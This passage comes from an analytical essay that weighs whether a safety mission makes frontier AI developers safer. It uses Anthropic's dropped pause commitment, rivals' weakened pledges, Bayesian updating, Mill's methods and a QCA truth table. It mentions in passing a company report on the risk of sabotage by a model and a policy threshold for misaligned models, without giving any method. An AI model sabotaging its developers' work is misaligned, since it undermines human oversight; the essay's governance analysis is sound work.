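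The timing of two policy changes strengthens the case against a mission effect. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards. In both cases it relaxed a requirement around the time the requirement began to matter, as we'd expect from a company that puts its business first.

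There are innocent explanations too. A company usually discovers what is wrong with a rule when it has to apply it. In the case of the research threshold, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement, although it judged that the model hadn't reached the level that would have required a full case. Anthropic also argues that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered very expensive safeguards.

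Supporters of a mission effect can say that Anthropic made the commitment it later abandoned only because of its mission. It kept the safeguards it had already built, and it promised to try to match any competitor with better ones at a similar cost. The company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. Without a safety mission, Anthropic might have had no such policy, and the others might have waited for a law.

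The mission may also have made it easier to drop the pause. A company without a safety mission would have to defend that decision on commercial grounds, such as the money and market share it would lose by pausing. Anthropic can also argue that the world becomes less safe if it falls behind, because it thinks a careful developer should be at the frontier. That argument may be correct, but it can justify continuing in almost any situation where competitors are less careful.

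To tell whether Anthropic's caution survives version 3.0, we should look for safeguards that burden it and that its rivals don't have. If it keeps or adds such measures, the mission is still affecting its conduct even though the promise is gone. If its protections come to match the rest of the industry's, the critics have a good case. Progress on the roadmap is weaker evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of the roadmap's goals, but one was to launch some ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than making them work, and the other was to complete an internal report.

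### Three rivals weakened their pledges too

The story of the RSP sounds like a safety company giving in to commercial pressure only when considered apart from the other developers. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. The table shows the institute's findings on the five firms that have published frameworks.

| Firm | What happened to the pledge | Who decides on a release |
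|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaced a unilateral pause with a promise to consider one, depending on competitors | The chief executive, with the officer responsible for the policy; also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if a comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors | The leadership, which can reject its safety advisers' recommendation; a board committee oversees this |
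| Google DeepMind | Effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions | An "appropriate governance function", with no named role |
| Meta | Retreated from its earlier commitments | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| xAI | No retreat reported | Not defined |

The details about each firm's pledge come from a single reviewer, although the institute presents the general retreat as one of its main findings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that its panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. They may be quick to see any loosening as a retreat, but that bias would probably make them too harsh on all four companies, and it wouldn't explain why Anthropic and Meta moved in the same direction.

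The retreats also differ in how far they go. OpenAI can relax a safeguard in response to a competitor only if this doesn't increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Its framework still lists a halt to development among the measures for its highest level of danger. Counting four retreats as equal hides such differences, and the institute doesn't give enough detail about Meta's to show how far it went.

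Still, the comparison matters for interpreting the Anthropic episode, because firms with and without a safety mission both weakened their pledges. They probably did so for similar reasons, since all of them were competing with one another under governments that were slow to regulate. If only Anthropic had weakened its pledge, we might suspect that its mission was a pretence. It would have been good evidence that a mission helps a company resist pressure if Anthropic had kept its pledge while firms without a mission weakened theirs. The actual outcome is evidence that a mission isn't strong enough to hold a firm to a promise that puts it at a disadvantage when its rivals won't make the same one. It is little evidence on whether a mission makes a firm somewhat safer in other ways. The comparison also depends on Meta alone, since it is the only one of the four firms that clearly has no safety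 mission.

xAI's record doesn't show that it was more faithful to its principles either. According to the institute, xAI's framework allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks found by a particular test. A company that promised little, like xAI or the four firms without a published framework, has few promises to break, so anyone who counts only broken promises will find more of them at the firms that promised most.

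The four firms may also have influenced each other. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and Williams and Freund worry that others will use it as an excuse. Anthropic's retreat can't explain OpenAI's current framework, which is from April 2025, ten months before RSP version 3.0, but OpenAI could have influenced Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Meta could have been following Anthropic's example, since both updated their frameworks in April 2026, less than two months after its change. But the institute doesn't say when either of them first weakened its pledge, and companies often spend months drafting such documents.

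If Google DeepMind and Meta did follow Anthropic, the similarity between the four firms is misleading. Anthropic's decision would have lowered its rivals' standards as well as its own, so comparing it with them would hide the damage. The same comparison hides any good Anthropic did when rivals copied its first policy. Dated drafts of the Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks, or evidence from the people who wrote them, would show whether the two firms decided to weaken their pledges before or after 24 February 2026.

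## How far should one episode, or one score gap, move a Bayesian's belief?

People who agree on the facts about Anthropic's dropped pause commitment still disagree about how much it counts against safety missions. Some think it settles the question. Others reply that Meta, which has no safety mission, weakened its pledges too. Bayes' rule helps locate the disagreement because it separates people's prior beliefs from how strongly they think the event favours one hypothesis over another.

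### The rule and the procedure

Take two rival hypotheses, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and a piece of evidence $E$. In odds form, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, or how many times more probable $H_1$ is than $H_2$ given the evidence. They equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if $H_1$ is true divided by its probability if $H_2$ is true. If exactly one of the two is true, odds of $o$ mean $H_1$ has probability $o/(1+o)$, so odds of 3 mean 75%.

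Bayes' rule isn't controversial. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) derives it in one line from the product rule of probability, which anyone who uses probabilities already accepts. The hard part is choosing the numbers to put into it.

*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) sets out a procedure for doing this in process tracing, which tests rival explanations of one case against detailed evidence from inside it. The researcher first writes down concrete hypotheses that exclude one another and are assumed to cover all the possibilities. Comparing a hypothesis with its bare negation doesn't work, because the hypothesis could be false in many ways. Suppose the police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. That is fairly likely if A's bitter ex-spouse did it and framed A, but unlikely if the killer was a stranger, so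 there is no single probability of finding the glove if A is innocent. "Missions don't make firms safer" has the same problem, because it covers both missions that change nothing and missions that make a firm less safe by giving it a reason to race.

A researcher can choose priors that reflect background knowledge, give every hypothesis the same probability, try several sets of priors, or report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own.

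The researcher's main task is to estimate the likelihoods, which are how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Each new piece of evidence must be judged assuming the earlier pieces are already known.

Fairfield and Charman illustrate this with a tax subsidy for wealthy Chilean shareholders, which Chile abolished in 2005. Fairfield's explanation is that the president challenged the right-wing opposition to support abolition during an election campaign about inequality, and the opposition feared losing votes. One rival explanation is that Chile's stable party system encourages cooperation. Another is that the opposition's rich supporters had less to lose by 2005 because they owned fewer of the eligible shares. Government sources said their coalition had considered abolition several times before and had always given up because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman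 judge this evidence 1,000 times more probable on Fairfield's explanation than on the party-system one, since the party system hadn't changed in the meantime. They judge it only about twice as probable on Fairfield's explanation as on the declining-shares one, so the strength of the evidence depends on which rival it is tested against.

They express these ratios in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 is 30 decibels, their benchmark for decisive evidence, and a ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels. Decibels are convenient because we can add them across pieces of evidence instead of multiplying ratios.

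### Three readers of the dropped pause

For the pause commitment, let $H_1$ be that a safety mission makes a firm clearly safer than it would otherwise be, and $H_2$ that it makes no real difference. (A fuller analysis would add the hypothesis that missions make firms less safe.) The evidence is that Anthropic dropped the commitment. The table shows three imaginary readers, with probabilities chosen only for illustration. The last three columns show how strongly each would believe $H_1$ afterwards, depending on the prior.

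| Reader | Chance of dropping it if missions work | Chance if they make no difference | Posterior from a prior of 0.2 | From 0.5 | From 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The first reader thinks competition would probably have pushed Anthropic to drop the commitment whether or not missions work. Starting from even odds, this reader's belief in a mission effect falls only slightly, to $0.6/(0.6+0.7) = 0.46$. The third reader thinks a firm with an effective mission would almost certainly have kept the commitment, so their belief falls from 0.5 to 0.10.

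All three think the event was more likely than not if missions make no difference. They differ mainly in how likely they think it was if missions work. People who say that a company serious about safety would never have done this are saying the event was unlikely if missions work. They also need to estimate how likely it was if missions make no difference, because an event that is unlikely either way may not change the odds.

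In decibels, the three likelihood ratios are −0.7, −4.3 and −9.5. According to Fairfield and Charman, the statistician I. J. Good thought one decibel was about the smallest change in belief that people can reliably judge. If so, the first reader can't reliably tell a probability of 0.46 from one of 0.5. Even the third reader's shift is far short of the 30 decibels that Fairfield and Charman treat as decisive.

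How far a belief moves also depends on the prior. Humphreys and Jacobs show in *Mixing Methods* that when researchers fail to find something a hypothesis strongly predicts, their belief falls most if it started at around 0.6 to 0.8. Someone almost certain of the hypothesis will reasonably suspect an exception, and someone who already doubted it has little belief to lose. The third reader follows this pattern, falling by 0.49 from a prior of 0.8 but by only 0.17 from a prior of 0.2.

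Anthropic's explanation of its decision barely changes any of these figures. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the fact that a source made a statement as the evidence, and asking how likely the source was to make it under each hypothesis. A firm that sincerely thought a unilateral pause would make the world less safe would give that reason, but so would a firm that wanted to protect its revenue, because the reason sounds good. The likelihood ratio for the explanation is therefore close to 1.

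### Keeping promises and being safer

The third reader may be answering a different question. "This firm keeps its promises" and "a mission makes a firm safer" are separate hypotheses, and the same event can be strong evidence about one but weak evidence about the other.

We'd expect a firm that keeps its promises even when they hurt to drop the pause commitment perhaps one time in ten, and a firm that abandons such promises to drop it perhaps nine times in ten. If we start from even odds, Anthropic's dropping the commitment lowers the probability that it keeps such promises to 0.10. Someone who thinks the escape clauses made the promise conditional would choose less extreme numbers. To estimate the mission's effect, we have to ask what the same company would have done without its mission. It would probably have dropped the commitment too, if it had ever made one, so the first reader's 0.6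 and 0.7 look more sensible for that question.

People often compare mission firms with their rivals instead, and here the rivals' own retreats matter. Meta's retreat can't tell us directly whether missions work, because Meta has no safety mission and its behaviour is equally likely either way. It can still tell us how much pressure the whole industry was under. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these are the chances of a firm weakening its pledge:

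| | Strong pressure | Weak pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with an effective safety mission | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Firm without one | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Suppose also that the initial probability of strong pressure is 20%. Before we look at Meta, the chance that Anthropic retreats is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.20$ if missions work and 0.34 if they don't. Its retreat therefore lowers our probability that missions work from 0.5 to 0.37.

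Suppose we already know that Meta retreated. The probability of strong pressure rises from 20% to 53%, and the chances that Anthropic retreats become 0.45 and 0.57. Anthropic's retreat then lowers our belief only to 0.44. If Meta had kept its pledge, strong pressure would look very unlikely, and Anthropic's retreat would have lowered our belief to 0.25.

This inference doesn't require Meta's retreat to have caused Anthropic's, and Meta's may well have come later. Fairfield and Charman illustrate this with an urn containing two red marbles and one black one. If you draw two without looking, the first is red with probability 2/3. If the second turns out to be black, the first must be red, although the second draw can't have affected it.

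If Meta was only copying Anthropic, its retreat tells us little about outside pressure, and the answer moves back towards 0.37.

### Counting the same trouble three times

Critics of OpenAI often list the failed dismissal of Sam Altman, the closure of the superalignment team and the resignations around it as three separate reasons to think its mission has no effect. Suppose each event is three times as likely if the mission has no effect as if it has one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/3. If the events were independent, even odds of a mission effect would fall to $1/3 \times 1/3 \times 1/3 = 1/27$, a probability of about 0.04.

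But Ilya Sutskever led both the attempt to remove Altman and the superalignment team, and most of the people who spoke to Fortune about the team said that its shortage of computing power got worse after the crisis. Once we know about the board crisis, the closure of the team is much less surprising on either hypothesis. Once we know about the closure, so are the resignations. The correct calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

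$$P(E_1E_2E_3 \mid H) = P(E_1 \mid H)\,P(E_2 \mid E_1,H)\,P(E_3 \mid E_1,E_2,H)$$

For example, the chance that OpenAI would close the team after the crisis might be 0.64 if the mission still mattered and 0.80 if it didn't, a ratio of 0.8. If the ratio for the resignations is 0.9, the combined ratio is $1/3 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.24$. The probability of a mission effect is then 0.19, more than five times as high as when we treat the events as independent.

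Fairfield and Charman note that the order in which we consider the evidence shouldn't change the answer, so we can check our result by reordering the events. If we start with the closure and give it a ratio of 1/3, the board crisis and the resignations must have a combined ratio of 0.72 for the overall ratio to remain 0.24. Someone who gives each event a ratio of 1/3 without adjusting for the others counts part of the evidence more than once.

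The ratio of 0.8 is debatable. One of Fortune's sources said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. If so, the shortage is partly separate evidence, and the ratio for the closure should be lower. A ratio of 0.5 would make the probability 0.13.

Testimony from several people may also not be independent. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating similar information from similar sources as one piece of evidence. In the Chilean case, they combined statements by a finance ministry official and the former president because the two had presumably discussed the reform. The six or so people who told Fortune that the superalignment team never got its 20% may likewise have discussed it with each other. If each account had a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and we treated all six as independent, the combined ratio would be 1/64, which is far too strong for one group's shared view of its budget.

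Supporters of missions can also make this mistake. Anthropic piloted the first frontier safety policy, wrote one of the most detailed ones and then came first in SaferAI's assessment of such policies. These facts are closely related, and counting them as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.96.

### Shrinking the score gap

The same reasoning applies to the scorecards, but here the hypotheses are all the possible sizes of the effect. Among the five American-owned firms in the Summer 2026 index, the mission gap was 1.14 grade points with a standard error of 0.53. Suppose a reader's prior for the effect is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\tau$. If the gap estimates the effect without bias and with a known standard error $s$, the posterior average is

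$$\text{gap} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

The fraction is always below 1, so the estimate shrinks towards zero. It shrinks more when the data are noisy or when the reader thought large effects unlikely.

| Prior standard deviation | Posterior average | 95% range | Chance the effect exceeds half a grade point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | −0.2 to 1.2 | 54% |
| 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.0 to 1.8 | 80% |

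A reader whose prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 is about 95% sure that a safety mission changes a firm's score by no more than one letter grade in either direction. This reader attributes less than half of the observed gap to the mission. A reader with a standard deviation of 1.0 allows for effects of up to two letter grades and attributes nearly 80% of the gap to the mission. Both priors seem reasonable, and no earlier research on safety missions would help us choose between them.

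Noisy studies exaggerate effects, so it is sensible to shrink their estimates. A gap of 1.14 could come from a large effect or from a moderate one plus some luck. If we thought beforehand that moderate effects were more common, we should give the second explanation more weight.

The formula treats the standard error as known, but 0.53 is an estimate from five scores. With three degrees of freedom, a 95% interval for the true standard error runs from about 0.3 to 2.0. Across that range, the posterior average for the reader with the narrower prior would fall from 0.84 to 0.07. To allow for this uncertainty, we can replace the bell curve for the data with a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The posterior average then falls from 0.54 to about 0.43 for the narrower prior, and from 0.89 to about 0.80 for the wider one.

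So far, the calculation also assumes that only the mission separates the two groups. Suppose other differences, such as money or the founders' character, could easily shift the gap by half a grade point in either direction. If we model that bias as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, we add $0.5^2$ to the denominator. With the original formula, the two averages become 0.36 and 0.74. Even with perfectly measured scores, the reader with the narrower prior would accept only half of the 1.14.

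### Joining episodes and scores

Multiplying the odds from the episodes by the odds from the scores would count the dropped pause twice, because reviewers for the Summer 2026 index had already criticised it. To combine the two, we'd need a score that leaves out the dropped pause, or a likelihood for the episode given the score.

Humphreys and Jacobs developed a way of combining evidence from within individual cases with data across cases. They divide cases into four types by how each would respond to a cause: adverse (the cause prevents the outcome), beneficial (the cause produces the outcome), chronic (the outcome never happens, with or without the cause) and destined (the outcome happens either way). Their running example is whether economic crises bring down authoritarian regimes. A regime that had a crisis and collapsed must be either beneficial, meaning the crisis brought it down, or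 destined, meaning it would have collapsed anyway.

The outcome here is a grade of C or better in the Summer 2026 index. Anthropic has a mission and got a C+, so either it needed the mission to reach a C or it would have done so anyway. As a rough starting point, only one of the three American-owned firms that we counted as having no safety mission, Google DeepMind, reached a C. If those firms are a fair guide to how Anthropic would have done without its mission, it had about a one in three chance of reaching a C anyway, so the odds that the mission was needed are about 2 to 1.

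Suppose that internal records show Anthropic's leaders giving up a profitable release and citing the mission as their reason. If the chance of finding such records is 0.5 when the mission was needed and 0.1 when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 5, and finding them raises the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If a thorough search finds nothing, the ratio is $0.5/0.9$, and the probability falls from 67% to 53%. In this example, finding the records would move belief further than not finding them.

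We also don't know that 0.5 is the right figure, so Humphreys and Jacobs put a prior on the probability of the clue. In one of their examples, a clue has a 0.1 chance of appearing in a destined case, and its chance in a beneficial case could be anything from 0 to 1. Starting from even odds, finding the clue still raises the probability that the case is beneficial to 0.83, because this calculation uses only the average of that range. It also raises the estimated chance of finding the clue in other beneficial cases from 0.50 to about 0.64. We could therefore use a record from one firm to estimate how informative the same kind of record would be at another.

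The weak point is the assumption that firms without a mission show how firms with one would have behaved without it. In one of Humphreys and Jacobs's hypothetical worlds, the cause produces the outcome in as many cases as it prevents it, so its average effect is zero. But cases that would show the outcome regardless have a 90% chance of being exposed to the cause, while cases that would never show it have only a 10% chance. By their figures, 82% of the exposed cases would show the outcome, against 18% of the others. Developers could show the same pattern if careful founders are more likely both to write a safety mission and to run a careful firm.

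A single case also can't show how large the effect is. According to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the development research institute IIED, the method can explain how and why a cause produced an effect but can't estimate an intervention's net effect. The result is also hard to apply elsewhere. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, expects few explanations of social life to hold widely, and notes that researchers often change their minds about where an explanation applies while studying a case. Even a complete account of Anthropic's decision would leave us unsure what to expect from another firm with a safety charter.

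### The dispute over the method

Political scientists disagree about whether this kind of analysis improves on ordinary judgement. In *Updating Bayesian(s)*, Zaks (2020) examined several of its supporters' claims, including that it forces researchers to take rival explanations seriously and protects them from confirmation bias. She accepted that it is a useful framework for research that goes back and forth between theory and evidence. But she concluded that, in its current state, the method introduces more bias than it corrects, and she questioned whether it was worth the time it takes to learn.

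Bennett and colleagues replied that she had misunderstood parts of it, including the requirement that hypotheses exclude one another. Bennett's later review gives the example of a car engine that won't run. A dirty spark plug, a clogged fuel line, and a partial fault in both are three exclusive explanations, although they share components. Similarly, "competition alone led Anthropic to drop the pause" and "competition and the mission together led Anthropic to drop the pause" can be rivals even though both involve competition. Bennett also rejects the complaint that adding hypotheses makes the number of comparisons unmanageable. A researcher can compare each hypothesis with a single reference hypothesis and calculate the other ratios from those comparisons.

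*Return to the Scene of the Crime* (Zaks, 2022) tested the method on what should have been an easy case, a murder with two suspects. A witness had seen Adam's car near the scene, card receipts placed Bertrand at an out-of-town restaurant, and Bertrand had left a voicemail asking the victim to drop off papers near the scene. Zaks gave equal priors to three hypotheses: Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim there for Adam to kill. Using likelihoods she considered cautious, she got a 92% probability that the two men had conspired. Yet she had no evidence that they knew each other or that directly connected either of them to the killing.

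The 92% comes from two of her inputs. She gave a conspiracy the same prior as either man acting alone, and she judged the voicemail 12 times as likely if there was a conspiracy as if Adam acted alone (0.6 against 0.05). If we give the conspiracy a prior of 5% and split the rest equally between the two men acting alone, the probability of a conspiracy falls to 56%. If we keep her priors but change the voicemail's probabilities to 0.3 and 0.1, it falls to 75%. With both changes, it falls to 24%.

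This supports Zaks's worry that a careful researcher can follow the steps and end up far too confident. It also supports the other side, because a reader can find the doubtful inputs in a written calculation and change them, which is much harder to do with a detective's general impression that the two men were in it together. Fairfield and Charman guard against overconfidence by repeating their Chilean analysis with several sets of priors, including one for a highly sceptical reader who gives Fairfield's explanation a probability of only 0.0003%.

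Equal priors aren't neutral, because they depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we list "missions make no difference", "missions help slightly" and "missions help a lot". Equal priors then give a two-thirds chance that missions help, before we have looked at any firms. If we combined "slightly" and "a lot" into one possibility, that chance would fall to one half.

Bennett concedes that a list of hypotheses may be incomplete, so a researcher can at most identify the best explanation considered so far. Every posterior in the safety-mission examples above would need recalculating if someone proposed a good explanation that wasn't on the list.

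### What the numbers are worth

Fairfield and Charman are more cautious about numbers than some of their critics suggest. They think that putting figures on qualitative evidence can hide its ambiguity behind false precision, and that one or two days of workshops aren't enough to teach the method. Their appendix on the Chilean reform alone is longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that case and three others. They expect little benefit when all the evidence points the same way or when all of it is weak. When the evidence is mixed, small changes in the probabilities can reverse the conclusion.

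They see more value in using numbers to find out why people disagree, and that applies to the argument about Anthropic. Some outside observers already doubted it would ever pause. For them, the retreat was likely whether or not missions work, so it should barely move their belief in a mission effect. Others had relied on employees' assurances that the policy was binding and would have given the retreat a low probability. The two groups could agree about what happened in February 2026 and still update by different amounts. These groups would do better to argue about whether the assurances were ever believable than about how bad the retreat was.

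Rough numbers are also enough to test the strongest claims. Suppose someone starts at even odds and says the dropped pause makes them 99% sure that missions have no effect. They must think the drop was at least 99 times as likely if missions have no effect as if they have one. Since no probability exceeds 1, they must also think that a firm with an effective mission would have dropped the commitment at most about one time in a hundred. That is very hard to defend when four of the five developers with published frameworks weakened or abandoned their pledges, by the Future of Life Institute's account.

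## What can structured comparison of cases add?

The statistical tests and the Bayesian calculations both required some idea of what Anthropic would have done without its mission. Researchers who compare countries have a similar problem and have long tried to solve it by picking cases that differ in only one respect. They also sort cases by their combinations of features, and trace single decisions through documents and testimony. We can try all three approaches on the frontier developers.

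### Mill's two methods

The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the basic rules for comparing cases in 1843. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Research method* explains them with the example of a school nurse. The method of difference compares cases that are alike in everything but one possible cause and the outcome. If two room-mates eat the same meal except that one also has coleslaw, and only that one falls ill, the nurse blames the coleslaw. The method of agreement compares cases that share an outcome and only one possible cause. If four students fall ill after different lunches and coleslaw is the only food they all ate, the nurse again blames the coleslaw.

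The method of difference works best when a researcher can remove the suspected cause and put it back, as in a laboratory. Sekhon points out that many people who think they are using it are using the method of agreement twice, once on cases with the outcome and once on cases without it. That is much weaker, because the two sets of cases usually differ in other ways too. It is also the best we can do here, since nobody can remove Anthropic's mission and observe the effect.

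We learn little from applying the method of agreement to the two highest scorers in the Summer 2026 index. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a safety mission, but both are also American companies that depend on outside investors, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Any of these shared features could explain the high scores. If we add Google DeepMind, the third-highest scorer, and count it as having no safety mission, the high scorers no longer all share one.

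### Three pairs of developers

For the method of difference, we need a firm with a mission and a similar firm without one. These are probably the best candidates:

| Pair | Gap in score | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 0.65 | Google owns DeepMind and can fund it from advertising; DeepMind is based in London and is about a decade older |
| OpenAI and Meta | 0.96 | Meta's main business is social networks; it gave away the weights of its Llama models; it has far less need of outside investors |
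| Anthropic and xAI | 2.01 | Elon Musk founded xAI; it didn't answer the index survey; it accepts military work on much looser terms |

Anthropic and xAI look the most alike, since both are young American companies that set out to build frontier models. They also have the largest gap, at 2.01 points. But their leaders are so different that we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the mission and how much from who is in charge.

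Some of the differences between developers may result from the mission. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If Anthropic has such a team because of its mission, the team is part of the mission's effect, and comparing Anthropic with a rival that has an equally good team would leave out that part.

Google DeepMind and Meta both lack a safety mission, yet they are 0.69 points apart, slightly more than Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Differences other than a safety mission can therefore produce a gap that large.

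None of the three pairs isolates the effect of the mission. Political scientists usually have the same problem. The methodologist Seawright quotes George and Bennett's view that "practically all efforts" at controlled comparison fail to meet the method's strict requirements.

### What the methods take for granted

Lieberson (1991) objected in *Small N's and big conclusions* that Mill's methods require four assumptions that rarely hold in social life. The first three are Sekhon's conditions for learning about causes without considering chance, and these firms probably don't meet the fourth either.

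- Causes are deterministic, meaning that a cause always produces its effect. But a mission might cut the chance that a firm weakens a pledge from 90% to 60%. That would be a real benefit, though most mission firms would still weaken their pledges.
- There are no errors in measurement. Google DeepMind's 2.01 is only 0.01 above the boundary for a C. If one or two experts had marked it a step lower in a single domain, it would have got a C-.
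- The outcome has only one cause. Google DeepMind got its C without a mission, at least on the narrower definition, so there must be another way to earn one.
- Causes don't interact. A mission may help only when a firm also has the money to pay for caution, or a board able to enforce it.

Mill would probably have agreed. Sekhon quotes him calling it "ludicrous" to ask how something could have helped one country prosper when another had prospered without it.

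The methods can still rule out absolute claims. Google DeepMind's grade refutes the claim that only firms with a safety mission reach a C, and Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause refutes the claim that a mission guarantees a firm will keep its pledges. Such claims are common in arguments about single episodes, though few careful people make them.

Mahoney (2000) distinguishes nominal comparison, which sorts cases into categories as Mill's methods do, from ordinal comparison, which ranks them, and from analysis within a single case. An ordinal comparison might rank firms by how strong their mission is. If we rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third, the ranking matches their scores exactly. But we'd be choosing the ranking after seeing the scores, as with the mission labels, and someone who ranks xAI level with Google DeepMind because of Musk's warnings would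 find a much poorer match.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

The three episodes described earlier became famous because something seemed to go wrong at a firm with a safety mission. We can't learn from a list made this way whether things go wrong more or less often at such firms.

Barbara Geddes made this criticism of Theda Skocpol's book *States and Social Revolutions*, in a dispute Sekhon reviews. Skocpol argued that foreign threats helped cause the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Geddes objected that, for this part of the argument, Skocpol had looked only at countries that had revolutions, although many countries face serious threats without having one. Geddes then examined Latin America, counting a threat as serious if a country lost a war and was invaded or lost territory. Of eight such cases, only Bolivia's was followed by a revolution within 20 years. Mexico and Nicaragua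 had revolutions without a recent defeat. Geddes concluded that Skocpol would have reached a different view if she had chosen a wider range of cases.

Sekhon agrees with Geddes about the choice of cases but thinks she misread her own table. It does refute the claim that threats always lead to revolution, or that revolutions never happen without them. To find out whether threats make revolution more likely, we have to compare two conditional probabilities:

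$$P(\text{revolution} \mid \text{threat}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{revolution} \mid \text{no threat})$$

The first probability is 1 in 8. Geddes hadn't counted the quiet periods needed for the second, so Sekhon estimated them by dividing the history of four countries into 20-year blocks, and got about 1 in 18. Geddes's data therefore weakly support Skocpol's claim, if we read it as a claim about probability.

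In the same comparison for the nine developers, both mission firms got a C or better, as did one of the other seven. If we treat the firms as independent and initially assume that every rate of getting a C or better, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely in each group, there is a 98% chance that the underlying rate is higher for mission firms. If we keep only the five American-owned firms, where one of the three without a mission reached a C, that chance falls to 89%.

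These percentages don't measure the effect of a safety mission. Sekhon warns that weak states may be more likely both to have revolutions and to be attacked. Similarly, careful founders may be more likely both to adopt a safety mission and to act safely, even if the mission itself has no effect.

Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, defend choosing cases by their outcome. They argue that this biases estimates of an average effect in a larger population, but that comparative historians often want to explain particular events instead, and so naturally study those events. This kind of research has to meet a stricter standard in other ways, because one missing factor or wrong fact can ruin the explanation of a case.

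On this view, a study of why Anthropic retreated can reasonably choose that case because it was a retreat. To learn how often missions restrain firms, we'd also need to look at decisions that nobody calls a scandal. For example, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. People who list the three famous episodes seldom include this refusal.

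### A truth table for nine firms

Researchers use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to find combinations of conditions that always go with an outcome. The method allows several different combinations to lead to the same outcome. The sociologist Ragin, in *The Challenge of Small (and Medium) N Research*, describes such methods as a middle path between case studies and statistics, usually for five to about 50 cases.

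The first step is to code each case yes or no on each condition. For the nine firms, let the outcome be an overall grade of C or better, and start with three conditions:

- Safety mission: yes for Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind is arguable, but we'll start with no.
- American-owned: yes for those two, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.
- A large, profitable business outside AI: yes for Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to an online shopping group. xAI is a hard case because Musk's other companies can support it, but we'll start with no.

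With these codes, Google DeepMind and Meta are identical, yet only Google DeepMind reached a C. QCA calls this a contradiction, and researchers often respond by looking for a condition they have missed. One candidate is a founder who had publicly warned about the dangers of advanced AI by the time the firm began. That is true of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and the founders of the other five aren't known for it. Adding it gives this truth table:

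| Firms | Mission | Founder warned | American-owned | Other large business | C or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | No | No | No | No | No |

The nine firms fill only six of the 16 possible combinations. A fifth condition would raise the total to 32, and nine firms would leave at least 23 of those empty. Ragin calls this limited diversity and considers it normal. One of his examples is Olav Stokke's study of when shaming works in international agreements, in which ten cases filled eight of 32 combinations.

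The answer depends on what we assume about empty combinations, meaning combinations of traits that no case has. In Ragin's example, every country with strong left-wing parties has a generous welfare state, but all of these countries also have strong unions, so we can't tell whether the parties are enough by themselves. The ten developers leave a similar gap, because none outside the United States has a safety mission.

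QCA deals with the gaps by offering up to three kinds of solution. Let $M$ stand for a mission, $W$ for a founder who warned, $A$ for American ownership and $B$ for another large business. A small letter means the condition is absent, letters side by side mean "and", and a plus sign means "or":

$$\text{complex: } MWAb + mWAB$$

$$\text{intermediate: } MWA + WAB$$

$$\text{parsimonious: } M + WB$$

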